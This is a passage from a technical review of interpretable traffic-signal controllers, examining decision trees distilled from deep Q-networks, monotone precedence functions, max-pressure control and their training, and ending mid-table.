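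They fitted trees with CART and with ID3 (iterative dichotomiser 3), an older method that measures how mixed a group is by its entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of each action. Entropy is 0 for a group with only one action and 1 for an even mix of two. Since every input is 0 or 1, a tree can split on a cell only by whether it is occupied, so the two methods differ mainly in how they rank the cells. Trees from both methods could grow to nine levels, which allows up to 512 leaves.

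### Agreement and reward

On the test data, the ID3 tree agreed with the teacher in 83.32 percent of states and the CART tree in 84.25 percent. These figures may be somewhat too high. The paper does not specify whether the test data came from separate runs. If the data were split by individual state, many test states had near-copies in the training data, because states five seconds apart in the same run are similar.

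When the trees controlled the signal themselves, both earned higher total rewards than the teacher, ID3 by 4.93 percent and CART by 3.94 percent. ID3 did slightly better even though it agreed less with the teacher. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a tree's structure may help it capture the teacher's knowledge. Chance could also explain the results, because they don't report the number of evaluation runs, random seeds or confidence intervals.

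In *Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show how large chance differences can be. They moved five types of learned controller between versions of the same Manhattan traffic, created by shifting each vehicle's departure by up to a minute. For four of the five types, the mean change in average travel time was close to zero, but the changes in individual cases had a spread of 3.6 to 6.6 percent. These numbers are only a rough guide for a single intersection in SUMO, because the study measured travel time rather than reward, on a network of intersections in another simulator, CityFlow.

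Suppose the total reward at this intersection has a standard deviation of 5 percent across runs. The difference between two averages of n independent runs then has a standard error of 5 × √(2/n) percent. With one run for each controller, that is 7.1 percent, so a gain of 4.93 percent could easily be chance. With 20 runs each, it is 1.6 percent, and the gain is probably real, although the one-point difference between ID3 and CART could still be chance. The required number of runs grows with the square of the standard deviation. *Using a Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent for Traffic Signal Control* (2016), an early SUMO study, reports a mean travel time of 157 seconds for its learned controller, with a standard deviation of 49 (n = 100). With that much variation, 20 runs each would be far too few to detect a gain of 5 percent.

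A surrogate can do better than its teacher. Xie and colleagues found lower average travel times for their readable controllers than for most types of teacher, but they had selected those controllers partly for their travel times in the same simulations. Zhu and colleagues describe no such selection, but their teacher may have been at a disadvantage, since they do not say whether it was still taking random exploratory actions in the compared runs. Their results suggest that copying the teacher probably did not cause a large loss in performance in this light traffic, but they are not good evidence of a gain. They also do not show how good the teacher was, because the comparison includes no fixed-time or actuated controller.

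### VIPER without the student's states or the weights

Zhu and colleagues write that they use VIPER to extract the policy, but their Algorithm 1 contains only part of VIPER's first round. The teacher controls every run, and a program stores each state with the teacher's action. After a step called "Clean the data", which the paper does not explain, CART or ID3 fits a tree. This procedure is behaviour cloning, because no tree controls the signal during data collection and every state counts equally.

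Both missing parts would have been easy to add. The simulator could already run a tree, as the final evaluation shows, and the teacher already produced the Q-values needed to compute the weights.

The omission did no obvious harm to the deep trees, which earned about as much reward as the teacher without training on situations their own mistakes led to. But the paper tests only light traffic, where queues clear soon after a mistake and behaviour cloning is least likely to fail.

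Garrido-Merchán's bound provides little reassurance for heavier traffic. With γ = 0.75 and disagreement in 15.75 percent of states, it is about 5 times the largest possible single-step reward. The greatest possible difference is 8 times that reward, so the bound rules out only the worst outcomes.

The paper also does not show whether weighting would have produced a better small tree, one that omits the teacher's least important choices instead of its rarest.

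*Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (2019) describes a fuller procedure for controllers of computer networks. Like VIPER, it resamples the data according to the importance of each choice, then refits the tree. It then removes the branches that add the least accuracy for their size. Pruning to 200 leaves lowered performance by less than 0.6 percent. An engineer would find 200 rules hard to take in either way, but the study measured how much performance was lost by using the smaller tree, and a traffic engineer would need that measurement too.

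Zhu, Yin and Chen (2023) published a longer journal article under the same title, *Extracting Decision Tree From Trained Deep Reinforcement Learning in Traffic Signal Control*. This is apparently the article that Chen and colleagues cite for its use of VIPER. Its procedure may differ, so these objections apply to the 2021 conference paper.

### The printed tree, leaf by leaf

To show how a tree explains the teacher, Zhu and colleagues printed a CART tree limited to three levels. The root tests whether "state[49] ≤ 0.5", which is true if cell 49 is empty. Each node also lists how often the teacher chose actions 0, 1, 2 and 3 in the states that reach it. At the root these counts are 3,713, 5,347, 3,612 and 1,180, a total of 13,852 states.

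The paper does not include a key to the action numbers, but it refers to action 2 as the east–west straight movement, which is third in its list of combinations. If the numbering starts at 0 and follows the list, action 0 is north–south straight, action 1 is the north–south left turn and action 3 is the east–west left turn. The percentages in this table are calculated from the printed counts.

| Cells | States | Tree's action | Teacher did the same | Teacher chose action 3 |
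|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49, 9 and 29 empty | 5,317 | 1 (N–S left) | 81.8% | 115 |
| 49 and 9 empty, 29 occupied | 681 | 2 (E–W straight) | 50.8% | 39 |
| 49 empty, 9 occupied, 60 empty | 1,023 | 2 (E–W straight) | 54.2% | 151 |
| 49 empty, 9 and 60 occupied | 411 | 0 (N–S straight) | 59.9% | 48 |
| 49 occupied, 40 and 30 empty | 2,584 | 0 (N–S straight) | 62.2% | 406 |
| 49 occupied, 40 empty, 30 occupied | 908 | 1 (N–S left) | 46.8% | 69 |
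| 49 and 40 occupied, 50 empty | 2,009 | 2 (E–W straight) | 66.1% | 42 |
| 49, 40 and 50 occupied | 919 | 2 (E–W straight) | 41.1% | 310 |

The tree's action matches the teacher's in 9,234 of the 13,852 states, or 66.7 percent. The paper does not report this figure, which comes from adding up the largest count in each leaf. Always choosing action 1 would match the teacher in 38.6 percent of states. The 84.25 percent in the paper is for the CART tree with up to nine levels, so an engineer who applied it to the printed tree would expect about half as many disagreements with the teacher as there are. In two of the eight leaves, the teacher chose a different action from the tree's in most states.

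The first leaf alone accounts for nearly half of the matching choices, and agreement in the other seven is 57.2 percent. The first leaf also contains most of the north–south left turns. The teacher chose that turn more often than any other combination, which is surprising because left turns usually carry less traffic than straight movements. One explanation is that the intersection is often almost empty when cells 49, 9 and 29 are empty. All four actions then have nearly the same Q-value, and the network may favor one for reasons unrelated to traffic. If so, VIPER would have given these states weights close to zero, and much of the tree's agreement with the teacher would come from copying an arbitrary preference.

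### The turn that never gets green

No leaf of the printed tree contains action 3, so the tree never chooses it, whatever the traffic. The teacher chose it in 1,180 of the recorded states (8.5 percent), which is about six to eight minutes of green in a 90-minute run. If the numbering above is right, drivers turning left from the east–west road would face a red light for the whole run, unless the layout also let them turn through gaps in oncoming traffic, which the paper does not mention. If the numbering is wrong, the same would happen to drivers on some other movement.

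The queue would grow with every arrival. At about 7.5 metres per car, 20 cars would fill the 150 metres that the cells cover, and later arrivals would not change the state. On a street with a short turning lane, the queue would spill into the next lane and block the straight traffic too. Some drivers would eventually run the red light or swerve into another lane. *GPLight+* (2025), which presents a method for evolving signal policies, warns of such abrupt lane changes when drivers cannot anticipate their green. Even a basic actuated controller would serve the waiting cars in their turn.

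Cell 50 is probably near the front of an east–west left-turn lane. Among states where cells 49 and 40 were occupied, the teacher chose action 3 in 2 percent of those with cell 50 empty and 34 percent of those with it occupied. Because of this difference, CART made its last split in that branch on cell 50. Action 2 is still the most common choice on both sides, so both leaves prescribe it and the split has no effect on the signal. An engineer who reads the tree quickly may take the split as a sign that turning cars affect the decision.

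Weighting could have changed the result. In the last leaf, the teacher chose action 2 in 378 states and action 3 in 310. If the average weight of the action 3 states were 22 percent higher than that of the action 2 states, the leaf's label would become action 3. Drivers would then get their left turn whenever cells 49, 40 and 50 were all occupied. The counts don't show whether the weights differ by that much, and a reweighted tree might have different splits from the root down. Zhu and colleagues could have checked using the Q-values they had.

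The tree with up to nine levels may well include the left turn, given its good reward. But an agency that wants a policy it can read is more likely to prefer the tree with three levels. The paper reports that performance improves with depth, but its text gives no reward for this smaller tree.

### How much smaller the tree is than the network

Zhu and colleagues also argue for trees because they are smaller. They report that the network has 1,419 parameters and that a tree with a maximum depth of 5 has 190, about 13 percent as many. But the network they describe cannot have 1,419 parameters.

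Each layer has one weight for each connection to the previous layer and normally one bias, an added constant, for each unit. Connecting 24 units to 48 takes 1,152 weights, and connecting 48 units to four outputs takes 192. The biases add 24 + 48 + 4 = 76. That makes 1,420 parameters, one more than the stated total, without counting any input connections. Even without biases, the stated total would leave only 75 parameters for those connections, enough to connect three cells to the first layer of 24 units.

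The printed tree uses cell 60, so the network must have at least 61 inputs if the numbering starts at 0. That gives it at least 2,884 parameters, including biases. With 80 inputs, which the cell numbers suggest, it has 3,340. The tree's 190 parameters would be 5.7 percent of that, so the error understates the tree's size advantage.

The figure of 190 parameters is also hard to reconstruct, and the paper does not explain it. A complete tree of five levels has 31 tests and 32 leaves. Since every threshold is 0.5, 31 cell numbers and 32 actions would describe the tree fully, for a total of 63 numbers. Parameter counts are also a poor measure of how easily people can read a policy, because 63 numbers that refer to unlabelled cells may be harder to interpret than a longer table of queue lengths.

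### What a question about cell 49 means

The paper does not show where each numbered cell is on the road, so an engineer cannot judge any of the tree's rules. For example, the second row of the table gives green to east–west straight traffic when cells 49 and 9 are empty and cell 29 is occupied. This rule is sensible if the vehicle in cell 29 is waiting on the east–west road, but strange if it is on the other road.

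Part of the map can be guessed from the tree's cell numbers, which all end in 0 or 9. This suggests blocks of ten cells. Four approaches with separate blocks for straight and left-turning traffic would make 80 cells. The cells ending in 0 seem to be near the stop line, because a vehicle there makes a particular combination much more likely. For instance, when cell 49 is occupied and cell 40 is empty, a vehicle in cell 30 raises the share of north–south left turns from 4 to 47 percent. The cells ending in 9 would then be at the far end of each block.

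That guess fits the recorded states poorly. Ten equal cells over 150 metres would each be 15 metres long, and a car travelling at 11 metres per second would cross one in 1.4 seconds. With one car every 22 seconds on each approach, a cell at the far end should contain a moving car about 6 percent of the time, but cell 49 is occupied in 46 percent of the recorded states. Either queues often reach back that far, which is unlikely in such light traffic, or the cell is much longer than 15 metres or in a different place. The meaning of the tree's first and most important split depends on which explanation is correct.

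With a complete map, an engineer could at least locate each vehicle that affects a decision. The rules would still be awkward, because traffic engineers think in terms of queues and a tree cannot add up cells. The same policy can therefore need a much larger tree when the inputs are individual cells instead of counts. Suppose the rule is to give green when at least three of a lane's ten cells are occupied. If the input is the number of occupied cells, the tree needs one test and two leaves. If the inputs are the individual cells, it needs a leaf for every sequence of results that ends with a third occupied cell or an eighth empty one, which makes 165 leaves.

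Zhu and colleagues give an example from a deeper tree, which selects east–west straight if cells 40, 49, 20, 1 and 41 are occupied and cells 50, 2, 21 and 42 are empty. They explain the decision as a response to more vehicles in the east–west lanes. Their explanation is easy to understand, but the tree does not compare vehicle counts. The rule would not apply if the vehicle in cell 41 moved to cell 42, even though the number of vehicles would be the same.

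Designers use cells because a queue length does not show where the approaching vehicles are, and a network can use their positions to time a green for a platoon. But the surrogate does not have to use the same inputs as its teacher. A program can compute queue lengths from the cells in each recorded state and fit the tree to those, with the teacher's actions as labels. Xie and colleagues similarly score each phase combination on its traffic features. If the tree then agrees less with the teacher, some of the teacher's choices depended on details that the queue lengths leave out. The engineer can add the missing detail under a name that makes sense at the roadside, such as "vehicles within 50 metres of the stop line".

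## Writing a monotone policy that an engineer can adjust

A tree that uses queue lengths can still contain strange rules. If CART kept splitting the ten labelled states of the earlier side-road example until it matched every label, the tree would switch to the side road at a queue of five, keep the main road green at six even though more cars were waiting, and switch again at eight. Ault and colleagues try to prevent such reversals by using a formula as the surrogate. It scores each phase combination, and each traffic variable should always push a score in the same direction.

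### A score for every phase combination

They call the formula a precedence function. It takes the traffic state s, a phase combination Φ and a set of adjustable parameters θ′, and it outputs a number g(s, Φ; θ′). The controller computes this number for every combination and gives green to the highest, a choice that mathematicians write as

argmax_Φ g(s, Φ; θ′).

The signal depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling them all or adding ten to each would not change it. A precedence function can be a Q-function, but it need not predict rewards, so a three-point lead does not correspond to any particular number of seconds of delay. This makes the teacher easier to copy, because a simple formula only has to give the teacher's choice the highest score.

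Under Definition 1 in the paper, a precedence function g is regulatable if, for every state variable s[i], the partial derivative ∂g/∂s[i] exists and is either non-negative in all states or non-positive in all states. This derivative is the rate at which the score changes when only s[i] changes. A score may therefore rise with the number of waiting cars, or fall with it, but it may not rise up to five cars and fall after that.

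With such a function, an engineer can explain a signal change by pointing to the traffic that changed. In the paper's example, green moves from phase 2 to phase 4 because more southbound vehicles and fewer eastbound ones are stopped. The same explanation could be wrong for a neural network, where a shorter eastbound queue might have raised the eastbound score.

### Equation 1 and its 256 parameters

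The formula uses six variables for each phase φ, and they cover only the lanes that φ serves:

1. the number of stopped vehicles
2. the number of approaching vehicles
3. the total time that the stopped vehicles have waited
4. their average waiting time
5. the average queue length, which is the number of stopped vehicles divided by the number of lanes
6. the average speed of the approaching vehicles

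It also accounts for the time lost in changing the signal, which falls into four cases. In a full clearance, every signal turns red for a moment. In a partial clearance, some of the new phases wait before turning green. A permissive clearance is a shorter partial clearance, usually after a permissive left turn, which drivers make through gaps in oncoming traffic. In the fourth case, there is no clearance. Each case has a flag, f₁ to f₄, which is 1 if the case applies and 0 otherwise. If two cases apply, only the one with the lower number counts.

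Equation 1 multiplies a traffic score by a clearance factor:

g(s, Φ; θ′) = [ Σ_φ Σ_i (w_i s_φ[i])^(p_i) ] × [ Σ_j (w′_j f_j)^(p′_j) ]

Here φ runs over the phases in Φ, i over the six variables and j over the four flags. Each variable has a weight w and an exponent p, and each flag has a weight w′ and an exponent p′. Each combination of phases has its own parameters, so phase 1 has one set of weights when it runs with phase 5 and another when it runs with phase 6.

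Each phase has six variables with two parameters each, or 12 parameters, so a combination of two phases has 24. The four flags add 8, for a total of 32 per combination. The usual eight phases allow eight combinations, which gives 8 × 32 = 256 parameters. The Utah intersection where Ault and colleagues tested the policy has two more phases, the northbound and southbound permissive left turns. This raises the number of combinations to 11 and the number of parameters to 11 × 32 = 352.

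Some of the parameters are redundant. For the flag that equals 1, the second bracket reduces to w′^p′, so two parameters control a single multiplier. The average queue length is the number of stopped vehicles divided by a constant, so it adds no information about traffic beyond that count.

If the multiplier is 1 for no clearance and 0.8 for a full clearance, a new combination needs a traffic score more than 25 percent above that of the current one. It must score above 12.5 if the current score is 10, or above 125 if the current score is 100. A proportional threshold makes some sense, because the seconds lost in a change delay everyone who is waiting. But the formula doesn't force the multiplier to be smaller for a full clearance, so that has to come from training.

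### Raising a weight for a short turning lane

Ault and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simpler, linear function that has four variables per movement and chooses between westbound and eastbound traffic. In their example, westbound traffic has a green light even though cars have accumulated in the eastbound left-turn lane.

| Movement | Queued | Approaching | Waiting | Speed | Sum of row | Score |
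|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westbound through | 0.00 | 2.10 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 2.43 | |
| Westbound left | 3.64 | 0.77 | 4.65 | 11.04 | 20.10 | 22.53 |
| Eastbound through | 1.25 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 1.98 | |
| Eastbound left | 5.32 | 1.67 | 10.34 | 0.00 | 17.33 | 19.31 |

The entries for each direction add up exactly to its score, so each entry must be a weight multiplied by the value of its variable in this particular state. The paper describes the entries as optimised parameter values, but the weights alone would add up to the score only if every variable happened to equal 1.

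Westbound traffic keeps the green by 3.22 points. The speed of vehicles approaching in the westbound left-turn lane contributes 11.04 points to the westbound score. Without that term, the score would be 11.49 and eastbound traffic would get the green.

If the eastbound left-turn lane is too short for its usual queue, the engineer can raise the weight on the number of cars queued there. That term contributes 5.32 and has to exceed 8.54 for the signal to change, so a 61 percent increase is just enough, with scores of 22.56 against 22.53. If the queue is five cars long, each car contributed 1.06 points before the change, and the new weight lowers the number of cars the lane needs to get the green from nine to five, everything else equal.

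An engineer can also predict the direction of the side effects. Raising the weight on a queue cannot lower the eastbound score, so in any given traffic state the edit may give eastbound traffic a green but cannot take one away. Estimating how much longer westbound drivers will wait requires simulation.

The edit takes more care in the full formula. In the eight-phase layout, a left turn belongs to two combinations, so the engineer has to change two weights. The effect of changing a weight also depends on the exponent p. Raising w by 61 percent multiplies the term by 1.61^p, which is 2.59 if p = 2 and 1.27 if p = 0.5.

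### Which restrictions make the proof work

Lemma 1 states that Equation 1 is regulatable, and its proof takes the derivative of the score. The derivative of (ws)^p with respect to s is p × w × (ws)^(p−1), or p × w^p × s^(p−1) when w is positive. The paper instead gives p × w × s^(p−1), with w where w^p should be. For example, when w = 2 and p = 2, the term is 4s² and its slope is 8s, but the paper's expression gives 4s. The error is harmless for positive weights because both expressions have the same sign.

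Other parameter values cause problems, and the paper gives no limits on the weights or exponents. The examples in this table are not from the paper.

| Weight and exponent | Term | What happens as s rises from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| w = 2, p = 2 | 4s² | The score never falls, and the slope exists everywhere |
| w = 2, p = 0.5 | √(2s) | The score never falls, but the slope is infinite at s = 0 |
| w = 2, p = −1 | 1/(2s) | The score falls, and it has no value at s = 0 |
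| w = −2, p = 2 | 4s² | The score rises, although the paper's derivative, −4s, is negative |
| w = −2, p = 1.5 | (−2s)^1.5 | The score is not a real number for any s above 0 |

An exponent between 0 and 1 is a natural choice for a designer, because it makes the twentieth waiting car count for less than the first. But the slope then doesn't exist at s = 0, so the function fails Definition 1 whenever a lane is empty, which is often. This failure is mostly a technicality, since the score still never falls as the queue grows. A negative exponent is a serious fault, because it gives shorter queues higher scores and leaves the score undefined on an empty lane.

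The clearance factor needs restrictions too. The proof treats it as a constant because it doesn't depend on the vehicles, but it does depend on the current signal display, which is part of the state. If the factor were 1 for no clearance and −0.5 for a full clearance, a longer queue would raise a combination's score while that combination had green and lower it while cross traffic had green, which Definition 1 forbids. The exponent p′ must also be positive so that the terms for the inactive flags, 0^p′, equal zero.

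The lemma holds if w ≥ 0, p ≥ 1, w′ > 0 and p′ > 0. Every parameter starts training at 1, which satisfies all four conditions, but later adjustments could move it out of range. A designer can prevent this by training unrestricted numbers u and v and setting w = u² and p = 1 + v². Alternatively, the definition could drop derivatives and require only that the score never falls when a variable rises. Any positive exponent would then be acceptable, including those between 0 and 1.

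### A longer queue can still lower the score

Definition 1 does not specify whether a variable should raise or lower the score. A score equal to minus the number of stopped vehicles satisfies the definition but gives green to the shortest queue. Some variables, such as the queue on the road beyond the intersection, should lower the score, so an agency would have to specify the right direction for each variable.

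A harder problem is that the definition changes one variable at a time, while an arriving car changes several at once. Suppose three cars have stopped in a lane and waited 120 seconds in total. Their average wait is 40 seconds, so the number of cars plus the average wait is 43. When a fourth car stops, it has not waited yet, so the average falls to 30 and the sum to 34.

The other terms in Equation 1 may not offset this. The following calculation, which is also not in the paper, uses a single lane, sets all parameters to their starting value of 1 and leaves the approaching traffic unchanged.

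| Variable | Three stopped cars | Four stopped cars |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicles | 3 | 4 |
| Approaching vehicles | 2 | 2 |
| Total waiting time (s) | 120 | 120 |
| Average waiting time (s) | 40 | 30 |
| Average queue length | 3 | 4 |
| Average speed (m/s) | 8 | 8 |
| Traffic score | 176 | 168 |

The lane should now get higher priority for the green, but its score is lower. Training may find weights that avoid this, but monotonicity in the six variables does not guarantee it. If the score used only the count and the average wait, both with exponents of 1, the weight on the count would have to be at least ten times the weight on the average wait to prevent the drop in this example.

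Average speed has the same defect, which could change which direction gets the green in the Figure 2 example. Suppose the 0.77 points for approaching vehicles in the westbound left-turn lane come from one car, and a second car appears behind it at a quarter of its speed. The average speed falls to 62.5 percent of what it was, so the speed term drops from 11.04 to 6.90, while the approaching term doubles to 1.54. The westbound score is now 19.16, below the eastbound 19.31, so the additional car causes westbound traffic to lose the green.

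The simplest remedy is to leave out the averages. The number of stopped vehicles, the total number of vehicles in the lane and the total waiting time never fall when another car arrives or stops. If a score never falls as these variables rise, and each phase counts only its own lanes, an engineer gets the more useful guarantee that one more car never takes the green away from its own phase. The car cannot lower the score of any combination that includes its phase, and it leaves all other scores unchanged, so the winning combination still includes that phase.

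However, the phase that runs alongside may change. Suppose each car on phase 1 adds one point to the score of the combination with phase 5 and two points to the combination with phase 6, and the rest of the traffic adds 12 and 8 points. With three cars on phase 1, the scores are 15 and 14, so phase 5 gets green. With five cars, the scores are 17 and 18, so phase 6 gets green instead, although traffic on phases 5 and 6 hasn't changed. Using the same weights for a phase in every combination would largely prevent this and also let an engineer adjust a turning lane in one place.

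Ault and colleagues note that people disagree on what interpretability means, and they assume that a regulatable function is interpretable. They did not test this assumption with engineers. It is doubtful as a general rule because Definition 1 sets no limit on size, so a monotone network with thousands of weights would satisfy it. An engineer can tell from monotonicity which way the signal will respond to more traffic, but not the queue length at which it will change. For that, a table of contributions like the one above, printed for each disputed decision, is probably more useful than a list of 256 parameters.

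### Other ways to build in monotonicity

The simplest alternative is a weighted sum of counts with no negative weights. Each weight is the number of points per car, and there are no exponents to interpret. The drawback is that every additional car counts the same, however long the queue is.

A neural network can also be monotone. If every weight between its units is non-negative and no unit's output falls when its input rises, the final score cannot fall when an input rises. With the most common type of unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged, such a network can produce only curves that are straight or get steeper, so the twentieth car cannot add less to the score than the first.

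*Structured Neural-PI Control for Networked Systems* (2022), which is not about traffic, builds a more flexible curve for a single variable. For positive inputs, the curve consists of straight pieces. The slope of each piece is the square of a trained number, so it is always positive. The breakpoints are running sums of squares, which keeps them in order. For example, if the trained numbers for two pieces are 1 and 0.5, the slopes are 1 and 0.25. If the breakpoint is at four cars, a queue of four scores 4 points and a queue of ten scores 5.5. A designer could give each traffic variable a curve of this kind and add the results. An engineer could then read the policy from the graphs and adjust it by redrawing a line.

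Decision trees can also satisfy monotone constraints. The fitting program rejects any split on queue length that would give longer queues a lower value, and it limits later splits so that they cannot undo the order. In the ten-state example, the program could still split at 4.5 and at 7, but not between five and six, because the tree would then switch at five and not at six. The constraint only works for an output with a natural order, such as the probability of switching. Four or eight phase combinations have no such order, so the designer would have to fit a separate tree to score each one.

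### Monotone scores in later work on signals

Explicit monotonicity requirements seem to be rare in work on signals since 2020. The clearest example is from Xie and colleagues, who have a large language model write scoring formulas and a program test them. Their "demand monotonicity" check requires that a combination's score not fall as the demand it serves rises, which specifies the direction that Definition 1 leaves open. Two further checks require that removing all demand never raises a score, and that a combination never scores lower because it already has green. Formulas that fail go back to the language model for repair.

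One of the resulting rules, copied from a network called FRAP, scores each combination by dividing the number of vehicles it would serve by 17 and adding 0.2 if it already has green. This bonus is equivalent to 0.2 × 17 = 3.4 vehicles, so before any site-specific offsets, a competing combination needs at least four more vehicles than the current one to take over. An engineer who thinks the signal changes too often could raise the bonus to 0.33, which would increase that minimum to six vehicles.

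The checks cover only sampled states. The program multiplies one variable at a time by 0.5, 0.8, 1, 1.2 and 1.5, holds the others fixed and compares the scores. A formula's score could still dip between the tested values, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge. A variable that is zero also stays zero under every multiplier, so the tests don't cover the first car on an empty lane. And because the other variables stay fixed, a formula that contains an average could pass and still give a longer queue a lower score. None of this matters for the rule from FRAP, because anyone can see that its score rises by 1/17 with each vehicle.

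*SymLight* (Liao, Mei and Zhang, 2025), by contrast, is readable but not necessarily monotone. It searches for short formulas that give each movement a priority. The resulting policy adds up the priorities of the movements in each combination and gives green to the combination with the highest total. The formulas may contain negation and division, so a movement's priority could fall as a queue grows.

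Their inputs also behave in a way that an engineer reading the formula would be unlikely to expect, because the vehicle counts are shares of all vehicles at the intersection. The paper illustrates how the search builds an expression with the formula WI × WI − WO, where WI is the share waiting on the incoming lane and WO is the share waiting on the outgoing lane. Suppose movement A has eight cars waiting on its incoming lane and one on its outgoing lane, and movement B has six and none. With 20 vehicles at the intersection, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.09. If ten moving vehicles arrive on other lanes, A scores 0.038 and B scores 0.040, so B now scores higher although neither queue has changed.

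### Max-pressure as a monotone rule without training

An agency can have a monotone scoring rule without a teacher. Max-pressure control originated in radio networks, where it decided which links should transmit data. As Al Asif, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms*, recount, two research groups independently adapted it to traffic signals in 2012 and 2013. *OCC-MP* (2024), which extends the method to favour buses and full cars, sets out the basic calculation:

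1. For each movement, subtract the average queue on the road it leads into from the movement's own queue. The result is the movement's weight.
2. Multiply each weight by the rate at which the movement can discharge vehicles, and add up the results for each phase combination. The total is the combination's pressure.
3. Give green to the combination with the highest pressure.

Suppose 12 cars are waiting to go east. On the next road, 10 cars are queuing to go straight, 4 to turn left and 2 to turn right, and 60, 20 and 20 percent of the arriving traffic usually join those queues. The average queue, weighted by these shares, is 7.2 cars, so the eastbound movement's weight is 12 − 7.2 = 4.8. Seven cars are waiting to go north, where the next road is empty, so their weight is 7. If both movements discharge one car every two seconds, the pressures are 2.4 and 3.5. The northbound movement gets the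 green despite its shorter queue because the road ahead is empty. Equation 1 has no variable for the road ahead, so it could not make this distinction.

The rule satisfies Definition 1 because pressure rises with every car waiting to enter the intersection and falls with every car queuing beyond it. Because the rule uses queue lengths instead of average waiting times or speeds, it avoids the reversal that occurs with a fourth stopped car. It needs only discharge rates and turning shares, which engineers can measure, and no learned weights.

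Unlike learned formulas, max-pressure also has a theorem showing that it keeps every queue bounded at any demand the network can serve. According to Al Asif and colleagues, the theorem assumes that queues take up no road space, that vehicles reach the next queue instantly, that each turning movement has its own queue, and that turning shares are fixed. Real roads fill up and block the intersection behind them. Researchers developed the method for radio networks, which could change links with almost no delay, whereas a traffic signal loses several seconds to yellow and red at each change. The basic rule has no term for that loss, so it may switch too often when two pressures are close.

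A learned formula is therefore worth using if it improves on max-pressure. At one intersection in Hangzhou, Xie and colleagues obtained a rule close to max-pressure. It scores each combination by adding its total pressure, the highest pressure in any one direction, a fixed offset for that combination, and a bonus of 0.15 if the combination is already green. Average travel time in simulation was 84 seconds, compared with 104 for max-pressure and 86 for the teacher network. The 19 percent gain over max-pressure may not carry over to other sites, because it comes from a single intersection and traffic pattern, and simulated travel time was one of the criteria for selecting the formula.

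The offsets deserve an engineer's attention because they could keep a few waiting cars at red for a long time, even though a constant offset leaves the score monotone. They are 0.42 for two of the four combinations, 0.24 for the third and −0.34 for the last. The last combination therefore needs a lead of 0.76 points over either of the first two to get green, or 0.91 if the other is already green.

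## Training the monotone policy, and its test on a Utah intersection

Unlike max-pressure, which has no weights to learn, Equation 1 has 352 parameters at the intersection that Ault and colleagues simulated. That is too many to set by hand, so they compared several ways of training them. They recommend Deep Regulatable Hardmax Q-learning (DRHQ), in which the readable formula, G, controls the signal while a Q-network learns from the resulting traffic. G is trained to rank first the action the network ranks first. In simulation, DRHQ cut delay by up to 19.4 percent compared with actuated control.

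### The formula controls the signal while its teacher learns

VIPER starts with a teacher that is already trained, but this method starts without one. When training begins, the Q-network has random weights and every parameter of G is 1.

1. The controller gives green to the phase combination with the highest score under G. During the first 20 simulated days it picks a random combination instead in 5 percent of decisions.
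2. It stores the state, action, reward and next state in the replay memory.
3. The Q-network learns from a random batch of stored records, as in an ordinary DQN.
4. The program draws further random batches, computes the network's current Q-values for the states in them, and adjusts the parameters of G to bring its ranking closer to the network's.

Only steps 1 and 4 differ from an ordinary DQN. G can take over the signal because Q-learning is off-policy: it can learn about one policy from the actions of another. Its target, r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′), uses the estimated value of the best action in the next state, whatever the controller did there. The network can therefore learn a better policy than G's from records of G's mediocre decisions.

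This arrangement suits training on a real street, as Ault and colleagues intended. The network never controls traffic, and an engineer can explain even a bad decision on the first day from the formula that produced it. To distil a finished teacher, an agency would first have to train the network in a simulator or let an unreadable controller run the intersection for a while.

In exchange, the labels are worse. At first they are almost arbitrary, because they come from a network with random weights. They improve as training continues, because step 4 recomputes the labels of old states from the latest network each time.

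A more lasting problem is that the teacher network never controls the intersection, so nobody observes how well it performs. Before running VIPER, an engineer can measure the network's performance and decide whether it is worth copying. Here, if the network overestimates the value of an action that G never chooses, only a random action can expose the error, and random actions stop after day 20. The replay memory holds 100,000 records. If the controller makes a decision every three seconds, the minimum phase length in the experiment, a 14-hour day adds 16,800 records, and the last random action is overwritten about six days after it was taken.

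### Why G cannot learn the Q-values itself

Ault and colleagues report that the simpler approach of running Q-learning directly on G, without the network, did not lead to a reasonable policy even in artificially light traffic. They attribute this to G being too simple to represent the intermediate functions that Q-learning has to pass through on the way to good action values.

Much of the difficulty comes from the form of Equation 1. Q-values are negative because the reward is the negative of the total waiting time, but Equation 1 produces only positive scores when its parameters are positive. A longer eastbound queue means more waiting whatever the controller does next, so it tends to lower the Q-value of an eastbound green, but it should raise that combination's score. Cars on the cross street lower the Q-value of every action but don't affect the eastbound combination's score, which depends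 only on the lanes it serves. G can still choose the right combination, but its scores cannot also serve as forecasts of waiting time.

### Three ways to fit G to the network

All three variants of the method keep the Q-network. They differ in how much of its output G has to reproduce.

Deep Regulatable Q-learning (DRQ) trains G to match the Q-values themselves. For each record, it reduces the squared difference between G's score for the action taken and the target used to train the network. Suppose two actions have Q-values of −40 and −41, and G scores them 12 and 11. G ranks them correctly and has the right one-point gap between them, but each score is off by 52, for a squared error of 2,704. Training would change the parameters a lot to correct an error that has no effect on the signal. DRQ performed so much worse than the other two variants that Ault and colleagues left it out of their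 plots.

Deep Regulatable Softmax Q-learning (DRSQ) first converts the Q-values in a state into shares that add up to 1, using the softmax function:

X(a) = e^Q(s, a) / Σ_b e^Q(s, b).

It converts G's scores into shares Z(a) in the same way and then minimises the cross-entropy, −Σ_a X(a) log Z(a), which is smallest when the two sets of shares are equal.

DRSQ requires G to reproduce the gaps between Q-values but not their level, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Ault and colleagues describe DRSQ as making G proportional to Q, but proportional scores can give different shares. If the Q-values are −40 and −41, their shares are 0.73 and 0.27. G scores of 12 and 11 give the same shares, while scores of −80 and −82, which are proportional to the Q-values, give 0.88 and 0.12. Ignoring the level helps because the level depends on traffic all over the intersection, which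 G's score for one combination does not cover.

DRHQ trains G to match only the action with the highest Q-value. It sets the target share to 1 for that action and 0 for every other, and it applies softmax only to G's scores. "Hardmax" refers to these 0-or-1 targets.

Two states from the earlier three-state example show the difference. In state A, the teacher rates keeping the main road green slightly higher than switching. In state B, the turning lane is about to overflow and the teacher switches.

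| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Q-values, teacher's action first | −40 and −41 | −30 and −70 |
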